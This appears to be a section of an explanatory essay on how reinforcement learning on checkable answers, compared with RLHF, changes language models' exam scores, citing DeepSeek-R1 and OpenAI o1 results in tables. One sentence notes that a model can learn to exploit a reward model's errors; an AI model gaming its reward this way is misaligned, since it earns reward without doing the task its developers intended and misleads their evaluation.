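*Primitives and Paths* (2026) helps to reconcile these findings by separating basic skills from the ability to combine them. A model may never produce a complete solution but still have the basic skills that training can combine into one. Whether the result counts as a new ability then depends partly on how "new" is defined. The distinction matters less in an exam, where a candidate normally hands in one answer and, without the answer key, would have little use for a correct solution among 256 attempts.

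### Exam scores after reasoning training

With one attempt per question, reinforcement learning on checkable answers has produced much larger exam gains than the 0.3 points in OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison. DeepSeek trained its base model this way to create DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the response followed a simple format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

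This run was also much longer than the one Yue and colleagues followed, with 10,400 steps and roughly 12 times as many sampled answers, and it used a far larger model. DeepSeek still describes the result partly as elicitation, writing that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential" for complex reasoning. Comparing the two models on AIME at large k would help test that description.

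The gain didn't extend to every exam. On MMLU, R1-Zero scored 88.8%, almost the same as the 88.5% in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) for DeepSeek's ordinary assistant, which came from the same base model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, R1-Zero scored 68.9%, seven points below the assistant. Reinforcement learning focused on mathematics, code and logic therefore brought no clear advantage on broad tests of knowledge.

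OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a similar contrast for o1, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The last column shows what share of GPT-4o's errors would have to disappear to produce o1's score:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 77.3 | 54% |
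| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | 23% |

The share of errors that disappeared was also smaller on MMLU, so its high starting score doesn't fully explain the small gain. Within GPQA, o1 gained 33 points over GPT-4o in physics and 8 in biology. Long reasoning probably helps more with questions that can be worked out on paper than with those that depend on remembering a fact. GPT-4o isn't o1's base model, so the two may also differ in pretraining.

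Many of the GPT-4 exam sections resemble MMLU more than AIME. The AMC 12 is an exception, and GPT-4's low scores on it left plenty of room for improvement through the kind of training that produced o1.

### Why RLHF had a different effect

The GPT-4 result and the reasoning results are consistent because the two kinds of training reward different things. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning on checkable answers can use the same objective as RLHF but replaces the reward model with a check. For example, one solution to a mathematics problem might be clear and friendly but end with the wrong number, while another is terse and correct. A reward model fitted to human preferences might give the first 1.4 and the second 0.9, so RLHF would favour the wrong solution. A program that checks the final number would give the first 0 and the second 1.

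Human raters value correct answers, but they can't always recognise them, and many of the requests they judge have no single correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, also warns that a model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks.

The final stage of training for the full R1 model lets us see both kinds of reward at work. DeepSeek continued to reward correct answers in mathematics and code, and in the last 400 of 1,700 steps it added rewards for helpfulness and safety. These are the scores before and after that stage:

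| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Scores on the two preference tests rose by 25 and 17 points, while each of the four exam scores changed by less than two. OpenAI saw a similar pattern with GPT-4. Training towards preferred answers can greatly change how a model responds while leaving its exam results almost unchanged. The comparison isn't exact, because R1 was also still being rewarded for correct answers, which may have protected its exam scores.

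DeepSeek also gave its model more freedom to change by setting the drift penalty β to 0.001 and, every 400 steps, replacing the model it measured drift from with the latest version. In the idealised formula given earlier, a reward of 1 with that β multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a 50% chance, the whole solution has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. It would never appear in a sample, yet ideal training could still make it the dominant answer.

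Even if reinforcement learning "only reweights" existing answers, there is therefore almost no limit in theory on what it could achieve. In practice, it is limited because the model has to produce a correct answer before training can reward it. Pretraining makes this more likely, and easier practice problems or examples from a stronger model can also help.

### How much post-training supplies in newer models

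Recent experiments suggest that the benefits of pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the amount of both. Models that predicted text better after pretraining reached higher scores with the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more data improved faster with further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning contributed more directly to pass@1 (the chance of solving a problem in one attempt), while pass@k (the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts) depended more on the scale of pretraining.

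Pretraining contributed most to the final pass@1 score when the computing budget was small, but with larger budgets the best results came from increasing reinforcement learning in proportion to pretraining. If each stage makes the other more effective, the share of a model's ability that comes from pretraining depends on how much of each the developer has already done.

Base models are still improving on exam questions. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's V3.2 base model scored 65.5% on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples, and the larger V4-Pro base model 73.5%. R1, which DeepSeek built from an older base model than either, scored 84.0% after post-training. Post-training apparently brought an older model to a higher score on this test than better pretraining alone brought a newer one. The comparison is rough, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and DeepSeek didn't test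 the three models in the same way.
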